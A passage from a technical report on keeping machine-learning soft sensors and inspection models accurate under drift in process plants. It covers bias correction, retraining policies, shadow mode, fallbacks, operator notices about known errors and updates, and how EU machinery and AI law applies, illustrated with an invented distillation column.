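A *bias correction* is quicker. The engineers average the differences between laboratory values and estimates, and add the result to the constant a₀. In the second winter this raises a₀ from 1.00 to 1.34. The faulty thermometer shows 93.3 °C for a mixture with 2.00 percent impurity, so the estimate becomes

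1.34 + 0.20 × (93.3 − 90) = 2.00 percent

Then summer pressure returns. If the thermometer has not drifted further, it shows 93.8 °C for the same mixture, and the estimate is

1.34 + 0.20 × (93.8 − 90) = 2.10 percent

The estimate is now 0.10 percentage points too high. The plant would reject product with 1.90 to 2.00 percent impurity, which is within the limit, or use energy to purify it further.

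Software can instead repeat the correction after every laboratory sample:

new a₀ = old a₀ + k × (laboratory value − estimate)

With k = 0.1, more than half of a sudden error is gone after seven samples, or just over two days, and scatter in the samples makes a₀ vary with a standard deviation of about 0.02 points. With k = 0.5, half the error is gone after one sample, but the standard deviation rises to about 0.06 points. Even the slower setting would closely follow a gradual change of season, but neither could follow a pressure change that comes and goes between two samples.

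A model that takes pressure as an input can remove the seasonal part of the error. Using a pressure-compensated temperature, the software would add 0.5 degrees to the reading in winter and nothing in summer. The 0.24 points of error from the thermometer remain until someone recalibrates it or adds a correction of that size.

Taking the effect of pressure from physics is safer than fitting it to this plant's records. Engineers cannot estimate the effect from the original summer data, because the pressure hardly changed. If they added samples from the second winter without first correcting the thermometer readings, the fit would attribute all 0.34 points to pressure, more than three times the true effect. The following summer, the estimate would be 0.24 points too low again.

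Replacing the model makes sense when no parameter values would fit, for example if a new feed turns the straight-line relation into a strongly curved one. After replacing it, the engineers have to repeat every test.

### How soft sensors adapt

*Review of adaptation mechanisms for data-driven soft sensors* (Kadlec, Grbić and Gabrys, 2011) sorts adaptive soft sensors into three types. A *moving window* keeps a fixed number of recent laboratory samples. When a new sample arrives, the software drops the oldest and refits the model. A *recursive update* adjusts the current parameters slightly to reduce the newest error, so old samples gradually lose influence. Repeatedly correcting a₀ is a simple case. An *ensemble* combines several models and can change the weight given to each. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) describes an ensemble of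 three models that estimates the amount of yeast in a fermentation and gives less weight to a model when sensor noise or drift makes it unreliable.

In another method, *just-in-time learning*, the software stores old readings with their laboratory values. For each new reading, it fits a small model to the most similar stored ones, uses that model once and discards it.

*Lessons Learned from Deploying Adaptive Machine Learning Agents with Limited Data* (Khuat, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods for estimating concentrations in industrial cell cultures from Raman spectra. The training data held more than 600 samples from 34 earlier cultures. One model was trained on all of them, while just-in-time learning used the 30 most similar samples for each estimate. The first new culture grew in a familiar medium, but an accident had raised its glucose to about four times the usual level.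 Two others grew in a new medium with a new feeding plan. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the range of measured values, and its lactate figures come from one of those two cultures.

| | No update | Daily update | Update after each laboratory value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, familiar medium, all past samples | 7.02 | 2.08 | 1.98 |
| Glucose, familiar medium, 30 similar samples | 19.84 | 2.33 | 2.22 |
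| Lactate, new medium, all past samples | 20.05 | 4.27 | 3.47 |
| Lactate, new medium, 30 similar samples | 34.98 | 2.84 | 2.20 |

Updating mattered far more than the choice of method, and daily updates brought most of the benefit. Using the full history worked better in the familiar medium, while using only similar samples worked better in the new one, probably because a few new laboratory values have more influence among 30 samples than among 600. The test included only three new cultures, so the ranking could easily change elsewhere. Bakirov, Gabrys and Fay (*Multiple Adaptive Mechanisms for Data-driven Soft Sensors*) argue against a fixed sequence of methods and found on process data that choosing among methods as conditions change can work better.

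Adaptation can improve a model's estimates a great deal and still leave them poor. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (Zhao, Yang and Wang, 2026) uses seven months of records from a plant that fuses fine iron ore into lumps. The software measures how far recent inputs have moved from earlier ones. For mild drift it retrains only the output layer of a neural network, for moderate drift the upper layers too, and for severe drift the whole network. The newest samples have no laboratory results yet, so the software fills the training set with older samples whose inputs look similar. This protects against forgetting, but if the relation between inputs and laboratory results has shifted, the network learns the old relation from those samples.

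The squared error of this adaptive model was 0.77, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. A transformer network with fixed parameters scored 2.54. For the iron content, even the adaptive model did worse than guessing the average. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the records, which largely removed the drift, the adaptive model's error was 0.24.

The system in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* leaves the specialist model unchanged and corrects its output. At the start of each operating period, a language model reads maintenance records and shift logs and judges what kind of error to expect, such as a sensor offset or a change in load. The system then adjusts the correction using laboratory values and process signals, shrinking it towards zero when the evidence is weak.

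In tests based on a sludge thickener in Nanjing, one frozen network had an average error of 22.96 (in thousandths) on changes that barely showed in the inputs. Retraining the whole network reduced this only to 22.90, while the outside correction reduced it to 18.33. The language model contributed little, since the error was 18.47 without its judgement. A safety gate that limits the correction had a much larger effect. Removing it lowered the error on these hidden changes to 5.31, but raised the error on changes visible in the inputs from 0.55 to 0.73, above the frozen network's 0.67. Even with the gate, the correction increased the error under sensor faults for two of the seven model types tested.

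### What can go wrong when a model adapts

An adapting model can learn to treat a fault as normal. Suppose a pump's vibration grows each month by 2 percent of its original level, and software raises an alarm at 10 percent above the average in its training data. If the training data stay fixed, the alarm comes after about five months. If the software retrains every month on the previous month's data, the vibration is never more than about 3 percent above that average, and no alarm comes even after the vibration has doubled. A gas detector could miss a slowly growing leak in the same way. In the column, repeatedly correcting a₀ would compensate for the thermometer's error while the thermometer kept getting worse. It would also copy any error in the laboratory's instrument into a₀. Engineers can limit the total correction, say to 0.20 points, and investigate when it reaches the limit. They can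 also keep the original model running unchanged for comparison.

A model retrained only on recent data can also lose accuracy in rare conditions. A 90-day window contains at most one full season, so by the end of winter the column's model would have no summer samples. Keeping some examples from every condition helps, but the engineers have to check that the old examples are still correct. Summer readings from before the thermometer drifted would pair each impurity level with a temperature that the thermometer no longer shows at that level.

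Recent data may also be too few or too similar to refit a model reliably. Suppose the engineers refit the column's formula on 30 samples from ten steady days, when the temperature varied with a standard deviation of only 0.5 degrees. The true slope is 0.20, and the refitted slope would be uncertain by about ±0.07. For a mixture 3 degrees warmer than the average of those days, that uncertainty alone could make the estimate wrong by 0.2 points. The same 30 samples would determine the average offset to within about ±0.04, so they are enough for a bias correction but not for a new slope.

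Finally, an updated model can make new mistakes even if its average accuracy improves. Suppose an old inspection model misclassifies 145 of 10,000 images and a new one misclassifies 100. The new model may have corrected 105 of the old mistakes and made 60 new ones on images the old model got right. If most of those 60 are missed cracks, the update has made the plant worse off. Inspectors who knew the old model's weak points would not be looking for the new mistakes.

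### Scheduled, triggered and continuous retraining

*Slack More, Predict Better* describes two common retraining policies for soft sensors. Plants with slow drift retrain on a schedule, for example daily or weekly. Other plants retrain when an error measure stays above a threshold for several periods in a row. A third option is to update the model after every reference measurement.

Continuous correction is the most accurate option for the thermometer's steady drift, which adds 0.02 points of error a month. With k = 0.1, it keeps the average error well below 0.01 points. A refit every six months lets the error reach 0.12 points, while the CUSUM detector with the higher threshold would trigger a refit after about 3.5 months, when the error is 0.07 points.

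After a sudden change, the alarm that triggers retraining may come at the third or sixth laboratory sample, when the plant has too few samples from the new conditions to refit the model. It makes more sense to correct the offset or use the fallback first, and refit once there are enough data.

Vela and colleagues note that many high-risk industries avoid automated retraining because it can make a model forget what it had learned, fail to settle on good parameters or depend on the random numbers used in training. Safety engineers also have reason to prefer frozen versions, because test results apply only to the version tested. A model retrained weekly runs for at most 168 hours before the next version replaces it. By the earlier rule of 3/n, 168 hours without failure support a claim of no more than one failure in 56 hours. Records from earlier versions may add some support, but only with an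 argument that the new version behaves similarly.

A frozen model still needs monitoring and planned replacement. Adding a small, bounded correction is often a good compromise, because engineers can test the model at both extremes.

### A controlled update

The engineers first record the new version's training data and how the sensors were calibrated at the time. They test the new version on samples outside that data, including some from after the training period, and compare it with the old version on the same cases. They do this separately for each operating condition, using limits set in advance. A version that is better on average but worse in low sun does not pass if performance in low sun matters.

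Next, they run the new version in *shadow mode*, in parallel with the current one. The new version receives live data, but its output goes only into a log. Faubel and colleagues report that shadow mode makes machine learning more reliable in chemical plants.

When a camera only accepts or rejects parts, inspectors can compare two versions of its model by checking only the images on which they disagree, because exactly one version is right about each. In the example with 10,000 images, the versions disagree on 105 + 60 = 165, and checking those is enough to show that the new version makes 45 fewer mistakes. This check misses mistakes that both versions make, so inspectors should also check a random sample of the remaining images.

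Shadow mode cannot show how the plant will respond once the new version controls the heating. A controller that follows a different estimate will run the column at different temperatures, so the engineers might first let the new version change the heating only within narrow limits. Two weeks of shadow mode in June also provide no evidence of how the new version will perform in January.

A named person then approves or rejects the change. Faubel and colleagues know of some sites where users choose the model themselves, often together with its developers. This tends to increase users' trust in the system, but updates take longer because the right people may not be available.

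The plant also needs to be able to return to an earlier version of a model. Engineers therefore have to store each model together with its corrections, its input preparation and the sensor calibration it expects, and check that these still match the plant before restoring it. For example, if they restored the old version of the column's model, with a₀ at 1.34, after a technician had recalibrated the thermometer, they would bring back the double correction described earlier, and the estimate would be up to 0.34 points too high.

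### Fallback

While engineers investigate or retrain, the plant has to keep running safely or stop. A *fallback*, such as the back-up arrangement in TR 5469, takes over when conditions leave the operating envelope, an input is missing or a check fails. Faubel and colleagues suggest keeping a backup model that is less accurate but more robust, for instance because it uses fewer inputs. The column's formula has only one input, so its operators would return to the laboratory samples. These come only every 8 hours, so the operators would leave a wider margin by aiming for 1.5 percent impurity instead of 1.9. If pressure became dangerous, the independent switch would cut off the heat, whatever the estimate was.

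The fallback must suit the conditions that trigger it. The thickener system returns to its original frozen model, which behaves in a known way but may give wrong estimates because it may no longer fit current conditions. Switching off is not always safe either. If a gas detector fails its checks, the safer response may be to start the ventilation and keep people out.

If running the column with the wider margin reduces output by 5 percent, a 90-day winter loses the equivalent of 4.5 days of production, because all winter conditions are outside the envelope until the engineers have evidence for them. The plant can compare that loss with the cost of extra laboratory samples. A false alarm that leads to two days of cautious running loses a tenth of a day's production, while one that shuts down the column for a day loses ten times as much. It therefore makes sense to reserve the *trip*, an automatic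 shutdown, for danger, and to use the wider margin when only product quality is in doubt.

The monitor that starts the fallback can fail too. Suppose it checks that the temperature is within the training range of 88 to 96 °C, but uses the same faulty thermometer as the model. At a true 97.0 °C, the thermometer shows 95.8 °C, and the monitor allows the estimate. A separate sensor would avoid this. A crashed monitor raises no alarms, so a working monitor should send a regular signal, and the fallback should start if the signal stops. Technicians can test the rest of the monitor by occasionally feeding it an artificial fault.

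Too many false alarms are also dangerous, because operators may start to ignore or bypass alarms. If real faults occur once every two years and false alarms once every ten months, about 70 percent of alarms are false. For trips, a common remedy is to install three switches and require two to agree, so that one faulty switch cannot stop the plant. If each switch fails to act in 1 of 100 emergencies, independently of the others, two or more fail together in only about 3 of 10,000. As with the controller and the pressure switch, a shared cause of failure would remove most of that benefit.

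## What operators need to be told

A drift alarm is useful only if the person who receives it knows what to do next. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) argues that the success of a fault prediction system depends much more on how operators respond to its alerts than on how accurate the alerts are. Operators of a learned component usually have four choices: rely on the output, check it against a reference measurement, switch to the fallback or call maintenance. Apart from legally required instructions, information that does not help them choose belongs in the engineers' records.

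Suppose that on a January night the invented column's estimate is 1.85 percent. A technician has recalibrated the thermometer, so only the winter pressure error remains, which makes the estimate 0.10 points too low on average. Individual errors scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. An operator who does not know about the winter error would put the chance that the next laboratory value exceeds 2.0 percent at about 7 percent, when it is actually about 31 percent. Waiting for the next sample may be reasonable at 7 percent, but at 31 percent it makes more sense to send more condensed liquid back down the column at once.

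### Working back from the decision

The table lists what an operator needs for these choices, with the column in its second winter as the example.

| What to tell the operator | What it helps to decide | In the column |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions covered | Whether there is evidence for relying on the output | 88 to 96 °C, at summer pressure and at the tested winter pressure |
| Direction and size of known errors | How much margin to leave, and on which side | 0.10 points too low at winter pressure |
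| Present conditions | Which of the instructions applies now | Pressure is in the winter range |
| Last reference check and model age | Whether to ask for a new check | Sample at 06:00 today; training data 18 months old |
| Signs of trouble | When to call someone | Thermometers disagree, or laboratory values are repeatedly too high |
| Action and authority | What to do, and whom to ask | The operator adjusts the cooling; the shift supervisor orders the fallback |

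The direction of an error matters as much as its size. If the estimate is 0.10 points too low, the operator should aim lower to avoid making product over the limit. If it is 0.10 points too high, the product is purer than the screen shows, and aiming lower would waste energy. An operator can't tell whether to aim lower from a notice that gives the error as "plus or minus 0.10".

A model's age is a poor guide to its accuracy without a recent check. At 18 months, the column's formula is still correct at summer pressure with a calibrated thermometer, but a new feed could make a month-old model wrong. Operators also need to know what a normal check result looks like. In winter, about 95 percent of laboratory values should lie between 0.10 points below the estimate and 0.30 points above it. One value 0.25 points above the estimate is no reason to call anyone, but two in a row more than 0.30 points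 above it would rarely happen by chance.

### What feature attributions leave out

Developers often explain a model's output by *feature attribution*, which divides the output among the inputs. SHAP is a common method. For a straight-line formula like the column's, SHAP multiplies the slope by the difference between the current input and its average in a set of comparison data. If the training temperatures averaged 92 °C, the average estimate was 1.4 percent. At 94.5 °C, the estimate is 1.9 percent, and the contribution of temperature is

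0.20 × (94.5 − 92) = +0.50 points

This correctly explains why the estimate is higher than average. The explanation is the same in winter, when the product at 94.5 °C really contains 2.0 percent impurity. SHAP uses the model, the current input and the comparison data. None of these includes a current laboratory value, so the result cannot show that the relation between temperature and impurity has changed. Two plants with the same temperature record but different pressures would get identical attributions.

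The explanation looks just as tidy when the thermometer is faulty. In the second winter, temperature contributed +0.26 points at the faulty reading of 93.3 °C, when the estimate was 0.34 points too low. In a model with many inputs, an unusual pattern of attributions could indicate a problem, but watching for one monitors the inputs only indirectly.

Attributions are more useful to developers, as Jutte and Odyurt found with their model for recognizing faults in a small computer. They calculated SHAP values for several components of the electric current, such as its peaks and rapid fluctuations, and found that the model relied mainly on the local level. In most of its errors, the model confused normal operation and a faulty fan, many times at levels common to both conditions.

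Jutte and Odyurt suspected that the model's inputs were too short. Each covered only 100 consecutive readings, so it often contained a single level. When they trained new models on 200 and then 400 readings at a time, accuracy rose from 83.8 to 87.9 and then 92.3 percent. They might have found the same improvement by trying several lengths, but the attributions gave them a reason to try longer ones. An operator with the same chart could not have lengthened the input, and the chart would not have shown whether the model still suited the machine.

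### What operators made of real prototypes

Much of the evidence about plant operators comes from EXPLAIN, a European project that ran from 2022 to 2025. *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*, a summary by ITEA, the research programme behind the project, reports that the partners worked on eight industrial uses. They observed and interviewed staff, built prototypes and revised them after user tests. One partner now sells a vibration-monitoring tool, and another uses a visual inspection tool internally.

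Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested a forecasting screen from the project with 14 control-room operators. Eight worked with copper flotation, which separates copper minerals from crushed rock, and six with a digester that turns wood into pulp. The screen showed a forecast, each sensor's importance to the model, the sensor readings and a summary of how accurate past forecasts had been.

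Most participants wrongly believed that the model adjusted the important inputs by itself to improve the results. A few thought it could change the process directly, for instance by altering the chemical dose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants were thinking of the automatic controls they already used. The mistake could be harmful during drift, because an operator who expects the software to correct the process may wait instead of acting.

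Participants who knew less about AI also commonly assumed that an important input was a cause. At the pulp mill, they did not understand why Kappa, the measure of pulp quality, was an important input for forecasting Kappa itself. Recent values of a slowly changing quantity can predict its next value well without causing it. Operators look for causes because they need to know what to adjust.

Some participants mistook the ranges in the accuracy summary for limits within which the process should stay. Even after the researchers explained that the ranges described past forecasts, participants generally did not use them to judge the quality of the explanations. For the column, this is a reason to translate an error range into an instruction, such as "order a laboratory sample", so that the operator does not have to interpret the range.

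The study had 14 participants, so it is better evidence that these misunderstandings occur than of how common they are. The researchers also held the sessions in a room away from the running process for safety reasons. Operators under time pressure might read the screen less carefully or rely more on the displays they already know.

The EXPLAIN project's guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, recommends showing uncertainty, although participants in a later flotation test differed in how well they understood an uncertainty band. The participants found an overview of the sensors more useful than a list of alternative models. They liked seeing how operators had handled similar situations in the past, but drawing the old curves over current data could confuse them.

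In another EXPLAIN test, power-plant operators rated feature importance as the most helpful part of a screen for detecting unusual behaviour. This is consistent with the limits of SHAP, because an alarm had already alerted the operators to the unusual behaviour, and the importance scores helped show where a colleague should look for the fault. The operators also valued a comparison of actual and normal readings, which their existing systems lacked, and wanted the software to alert them without acting on its own.

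Visual inspection staff, by contrast, wanted to know which quality criterion a product had failed and where the defect was in the image. According to the EXPLAIN Project, they also need to know what data the developers used for training, who labelled it and when the model was last updated. The date is particularly useful after a change of camera or product, because it shows whether the training data could have included the new one.

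### How much to say, and to whom

Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing model requirements for explainable AI*, asked staff at the plastics company REHAU what they would want from software that recommends machine settings. After a pilot interview with a director, they interviewed four employees for about 45 minutes each. The two former operators among them said operators prefer two or three sentences of text to graphs or dashboards, and all four advised against formulas. One of the former operators thought explanations should appear only on request.

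Nobody in the four main interviews was working as an operator at the time, so these opinions are partly secondhand. The power-plant operators had a different view and found a dashboard valuable, although they too wanted it on demand. The difference may be due to their tasks, since tracing a fault through a power station requires comparing many readings, while an operator adjusting an extruder may only need to know which setting to change and why.

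Heider and colleagues found larger differences between jobs. Team leaders may find graphs useful, process engineers want as much information as possible, and data scientists want to see how the data was split into training and test sets and check for drift. Separate levels of detail make more sense than a personal version for each operator. One interviewee warned that team leaders and process engineers would find it harder to help if they found a different explanation at every machine.

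The interviews also suggest that explanations given only on request may come too late. One former operator expected colleagues to accept suggestions without asking about the training data as long as the predictions were correct. If the model drifted slowly, such operators would start asking only after its predictions had become noticeably wrong. The main screen should therefore show any known error that changes what operators should do now, while the training history can remain a click away.

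### Do warnings improve decisions?

Operators' preferences do not show which information improves their decisions. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) recommends involving operators in development or training them to interpret uncertainty. Where that is impractical, it recommends that the software flag highly uncertain estimates as possibly unreliable. This advice is plausible, but it is not based on a comparison of operators with and without such flags.

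The same paper advises operators to trigger a safety barrier when uncertainty is high. It argues that this adds no risk because an independent emergency shutdown remains in place. Whether it adds risk depends on the barrier because, as with fallbacks, switching a process off is not always safe.

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which four groups of 23 participants worked in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant, each group with a different level of support. One group had no alarm rationalization, the practice of reviewing alarms so that operators receive only those they need, and another had an AI decision support system. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and the mean age was 25. The experiment tested AI support as a whole, so even a large benefit would not show whether operators decide better when the software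 displays its limits.

Groups of this size can miss a useful effect. Suppose each participant makes one decision, and half of those who get no drift notice decide correctly. An experiment with 23 people per group then has an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement only if the notice raises that share to about 86 percent. Detecting an increase from 50 to 60 percent would take about 380 people per group. Few plants have that many operators, so experimenters would need to observe many decisions by each person.

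The test should include situations in which the model is right, because counting only the mistakes operators catch would make a vague warning look better than it is. Suppose the model is wrong in 10 of 100 situations. If a vague warning makes operators check half the situations at random, they catch about five mistakes but order about 45 unnecessary laboratory samples. A specific notice might lead them to check 12 situations and catch nine mistakes, with only three unnecessary samples.

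People can rely too much on a system because of what they heard before using it. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Mayer and others in which people with high expectations relied too much on automation, while those with neutral expectations tended to adjust their reliance appropriately. A high accuracy figure on the screen could have a similar effect, particularly if it was measured in easier conditions than the operator faces.

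Too many warnings can be as unhelpful as none. As calculated earlier, drift detectors on 50 models could give several false alarms a month. In alarm management, an alarm usually means that something requires a timely response from the operator, which slow drift rarely does. Drift in the column's thermometer adds less than 0.001 points of error a day, so its alarm can go to an engineer as a job for the next working day. But the operator needs an immediate alarm if the pressure leaves the tested range while the product is close to its limit.

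### A notice for the column

The following notice applies to the second winter, after the technician has recalibrated the thermometer and installed another beside it. The engineers have accepted their 27 winter samples as evidence for using the estimate at the pressure they tested. They are still preparing a version that corrects for pressure. The main screen shows three short instructions:

> **Impurity estimate at winter pressure**
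>
> The estimate is about 0.1 percentage points too low. Keep it at or below 1.8 percent (1.9 in summer). If it rises above 1.8, increase the cooling liquid and order a laboratory sample.

The rest appears on request:

- **Purpose:** The model estimates impurity from the temperature near the top. It does not control the column.
- **Tested range:** 88 to 96 °C, at summer pressure and at this January's pressure. Outside this range, tell the shift supervisor, who will switch to laboratory samples and a target of 1.5 percent.
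- **Laboratory check:** The last sample, at 06:00 today, was 0.08 points above the estimate, which is normal in winter. If two in a row are more than 0.3 points above it, call the process engineer.
- **Thermometers:** The last calibration was on 12 January. If the daily averages differ by more than 0.12 °C from their usual difference, call maintenance. If they differ by more than 0.5 °C, also switch to laboratory samples.
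- **Model:** The training data are 18 months old. Only the process engineer may change the formula.
- **End of notice:** The winter target ends when summer pressure returns or a new version starts.

An estimate of 1.8 percent in winter corresponds to a true average of 1.9 percent, the same target as in summer. The two thermometer limits lead to different actions because 0.12 °C changes the estimate by about 0.02 points, while 0.5 °C changes it by 0.10. Engineers should try the wording on several operators before using it, and ask each what they would do at an estimate of 1.85.

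A notice that reads "Accuracy 98 percent; may degrade" would be less useful. A percentage of correct estimates is meaningless without a tolerance. The 98 percent could be true in summer, when that share of the column's estimates is within about 0.23 points of the laboratory value, but only about 90 percent are that close in winter. Even with the winter figure, an operator would not know that the estimates are too low, and "may degrade" is the same advice at 1.2 percent impurity as at 1.95 percent.

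### When an update changes the answer

The winter notice must be removed as soon as the version with pressure correction starts, because operators who kept the corrected estimate at 1.8 would make the product purer than necessary. Some operators may have noticed during the winter that laboratory values were usually higher than the estimate and begun adding 0.1 to it in their heads. They will keep doing so if nobody tells them about the update.

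Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) examine *update opacity*, a user's inability to tell why a new version gives a different output for the same input. It can arise because nobody recorded the change, or because the user cannot access the record or cannot understand it. "New pressure term active" might be enough for an engineer, but an operator needs to know that winter estimates are now about 0.1 points higher and that the usual target of 1.9 percent applies again.

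Announcing every update would overload users, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. Developers first choose a set of measures, such as accuracy and robustness, and record their values at deployment as m(t₀). They also divide the possible values into levels. If an update moves the system to another level, it needs a stronger response, such as a new assessment or a return to the old version. For updates within a level, developers calculate the new values m(tᵢ) and apply the rule

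if Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε, tell the users

Here Δ is the distance between the two sets of values, and ε is the threshold. The simplest distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all the measures, weighted if some matter more than others.

The column shows why the choice of measures matters. Suppose the engineers record only the average error and the share of estimates that miss the laboratory value by more than 0.2 points. At deployment in summer, the average error was zero and the share was 4.6 percent. After the pressure correction, both are the same in winter. The distance is therefore zero and the rule would not require a notice, even though every winter estimate has risen by 0.10 points.

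Engineers can avoid this by also running both versions on the same recorded cases and measuring how much their outputs differ. This comparison fits the proposal, which leaves the choice of measures open and lists changes in a system's behaviour among the things worth disclosing. It would also help with the inspection camera described earlier, whose update raised accuracy by only 0.45 percentage points but changed 165 decisions.

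Comparing each version with the original catches small changes that add up. If each update raises the estimate by 0.02 points and ε is 0.05, no single step exceeds the threshold, but the total does at the third update. But from then on, even a tiny update would trigger another notice. Once all the operators know about the new version, it may be better to compare later updates with that one instead.

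### A medical example and its limits

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate their proposal with a hypothetical system that advises hospital staff on where to treat stroke patients. After eight months, new scanner software changes the images, so the developer retrains the model. Overall performance improves slightly, but the system now recommends a transfer to a specialist centre more often for some elderly patients. Doctors who learned how the old version behaved may misjudge the new recommendations.

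In the example, a banner on the doctors' screen shows the date of the update and a warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. One click opens a summary of what changed, for whom and in which direction, while auditors get a full record. These levels of detail also suit a plant. But a doctor in a hurry may never open the summary, and the banner does not show whether transfers have become more or less frequent. The column's main screen should show the direction of the change.

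Users would also acknowledge the notice, so that investigators could later tell who had received it. In a plant with several shifts, the notice would have to stay on the screen until every crew had acknowledged it. However, an acknowledgement is weak evidence that someone understood the notice. Some of the operators in the flotation and digester tests misread the accuracy ranges, and an acknowledgement would not have revealed their mistake. An acknowledgement could even make it easier to blame an operator for a badly written notice.

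The threshold rule is a proposal, and Ferrario and Hatherley call for research on how different notices affect the way people use such systems. A plant that adopts the rule should treat the first few updates as a trial.

### Who sets the threshold

Ferrario and Hatherley expect the measures and thresholds to depend on the use, with documented reasons for each choice. The provider is responsible for the decision not to tell users about an update that falls below the threshold. This gives the provider a reason to set the threshold carefully, though perhaps too low, because announcing every update is an easy way to avoid blame. A provider that wants its product to seem stable has a reason to set it too high.

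The provider also may not know how close the plant runs to its limits. The invented column aims for 1.9 percent impurity with a limit of 2.0, so a change of 0.05 points uses up half the margin. At a plant whose product normally contains 1.2 percent, the same change would hardly matter. It therefore makes sense for the plant's process engineers and operators to set the threshold together, and for the provider to supply the comparison of old and new outputs.

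Engineers can initially set the threshold for notifying operators at the smallest change that would alter an operator's decision. To find it, they could show operators pairs of old and new estimates for familiar situations before an update and ask them what they would do in each case. After the update, the engineers can check whether the threshold was right. If a change below it surprised operators, it was too high. If operators acknowledged several notices in a row without having to do anything differently, it was probably too low.

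## What regulators and assessors need to be shown

Regulators and independent assessors have to judge whether a learned component will stay safe for years in conditions they will not see. They need the evidence behind the notices on an operator's screen, because the notices leave most of it out. How much evidence a plant must show them depends on the law that covers the component.

### Which EU law applies

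The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI, with its most detailed requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. A camera that stops a robot when someone comes too close could have fallen under both.

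The EU removed most of this overlap when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Manufacturers of Section A products must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, alongside the law for their product. For Section B products, only a few articles of the Act apply, and the high-risk requirements have to come through the product law.

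The European Commission must therefore add the high-risk requirements to the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, rules it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the Council. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and, under the Omnibus, must reflect both the AI Act's requirements for the system itself and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. In August 2026, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) described the delegated act as still to come and noted that the effect of the change will depend on the act's content.

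| Use | Main source of the requirements | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in machinery | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027; AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component in pressure equipment or equipment for explosive atmospheres, if the product needs third-party assessment | AI Act and the law for the product | 2 August 2028 for the AI Act |
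| Soft sensor or camera used only for product quality | Usually none of the high-risk requirements | – |

The invented distillation column is probably pressure equipment, since a column has no drive or moving parts, although its pumps are machinery. The column's estimator only helps operators meet a quality limit. Under the Omnibus, an AI system does not fulfil a safety function if its sole purpose is, for example, to optimize performance or to control quality where safety is not at stake.

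Under the amended definition, a component also counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose, if its failure endangers people or property. If a controller used the estimate to set the heating, and a badly wrong estimate could lead to overpressure, the plant would struggle to argue that the estimator was only there to save energy. An independent pressure switch would greatly reduce the danger, but the definition does not mention other safeguards. The plant would have to explain in its file why a wrong estimate cannot hurt anyone.

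The AI Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model. A waterworks could therefore avoid new obligations by leaving an old safety model unchanged, which gives it a reason to postpone retraining when the model may need it most.

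### Does a frozen model evolve?

Part A of Annex I to the Machinery Regulation lists the products that need outside assessment, not just the manufacturer's declaration that they comply. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. A *notified body*, an organization that a member state has authorized to assess products, does the assessment. It may examine a sample of the design, check each unit, or approve and audit the manufacturer's whole quality system.

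The regulation does not define "self-evolving". On the narrow reading, the term covers only components that keep learning while in use, so a frozen model would not count. A participant in a webinar on the regulation read the term this way, in a question recorded by the European Committee for Standardization (CEN, 2024).

Intertek (2025) prefers a broad reading, in which a model counts if its behaviour came from machine learning, even if its parameters are fixed. It argues that the unpredictability that concerns regulators comes from how the model was made and remains after learning stops. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it would benefit if more products needed assessment, but its argument is consistent with much of what makes learned components hard to guarantee.

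The wording of the Machinery Regulation favours the narrow reading. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a product's behaviour during its life, and a frozen model has no intended evolution. The broader reading has some support because one possible reason for putting a risky category in Part A is uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of new technologies, which also exists for frozen neural networks. A manufacturer that relies on the narrow reading is probably right but takes a legal risk.

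The dispute makes little difference for some products. Devices that detect people are in Part B of the same annex, where a manufacturer can assess its own product only if it follows harmonized standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonized standards are European standards that the EU has officially accepted as a way of meeting a law. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that none were available for AI under the Machinery Regulation. Until some are available, a notified body must assess any camera that uses a frozen model to detect people, under either reading.

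The reading does determine who can assess safety components that are in neither part. For example, if a device that monitors the load on a crane contains a frozen model, the manufacturer can assess it without a notified body on the narrow reading but needs one on the broad reading.

The European Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation with a group of experts. The guide may settle how the regulation is applied in practice, but the draft minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that it will not be binding. A subgroup of 41 members works on AI in safety functions. According to a progress report by the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025), its drafting teams were to produce texts by 12 January 2026. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by a compliance software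 vendor, reported in November 2026 that the experts had endorsed four other chapters but that the drafts on AI still lacked full approval.

*Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, advises that when a machine has a built-in self-evolving system, the notified body should assess only that system, not the complete machine. A certificate issued on that basis does not cover the rest of the machine, where drift often starts, for example in a lamp, a lens or a worn gearbox. The assessor therefore still needs to know which parts of the machine the model depends on.

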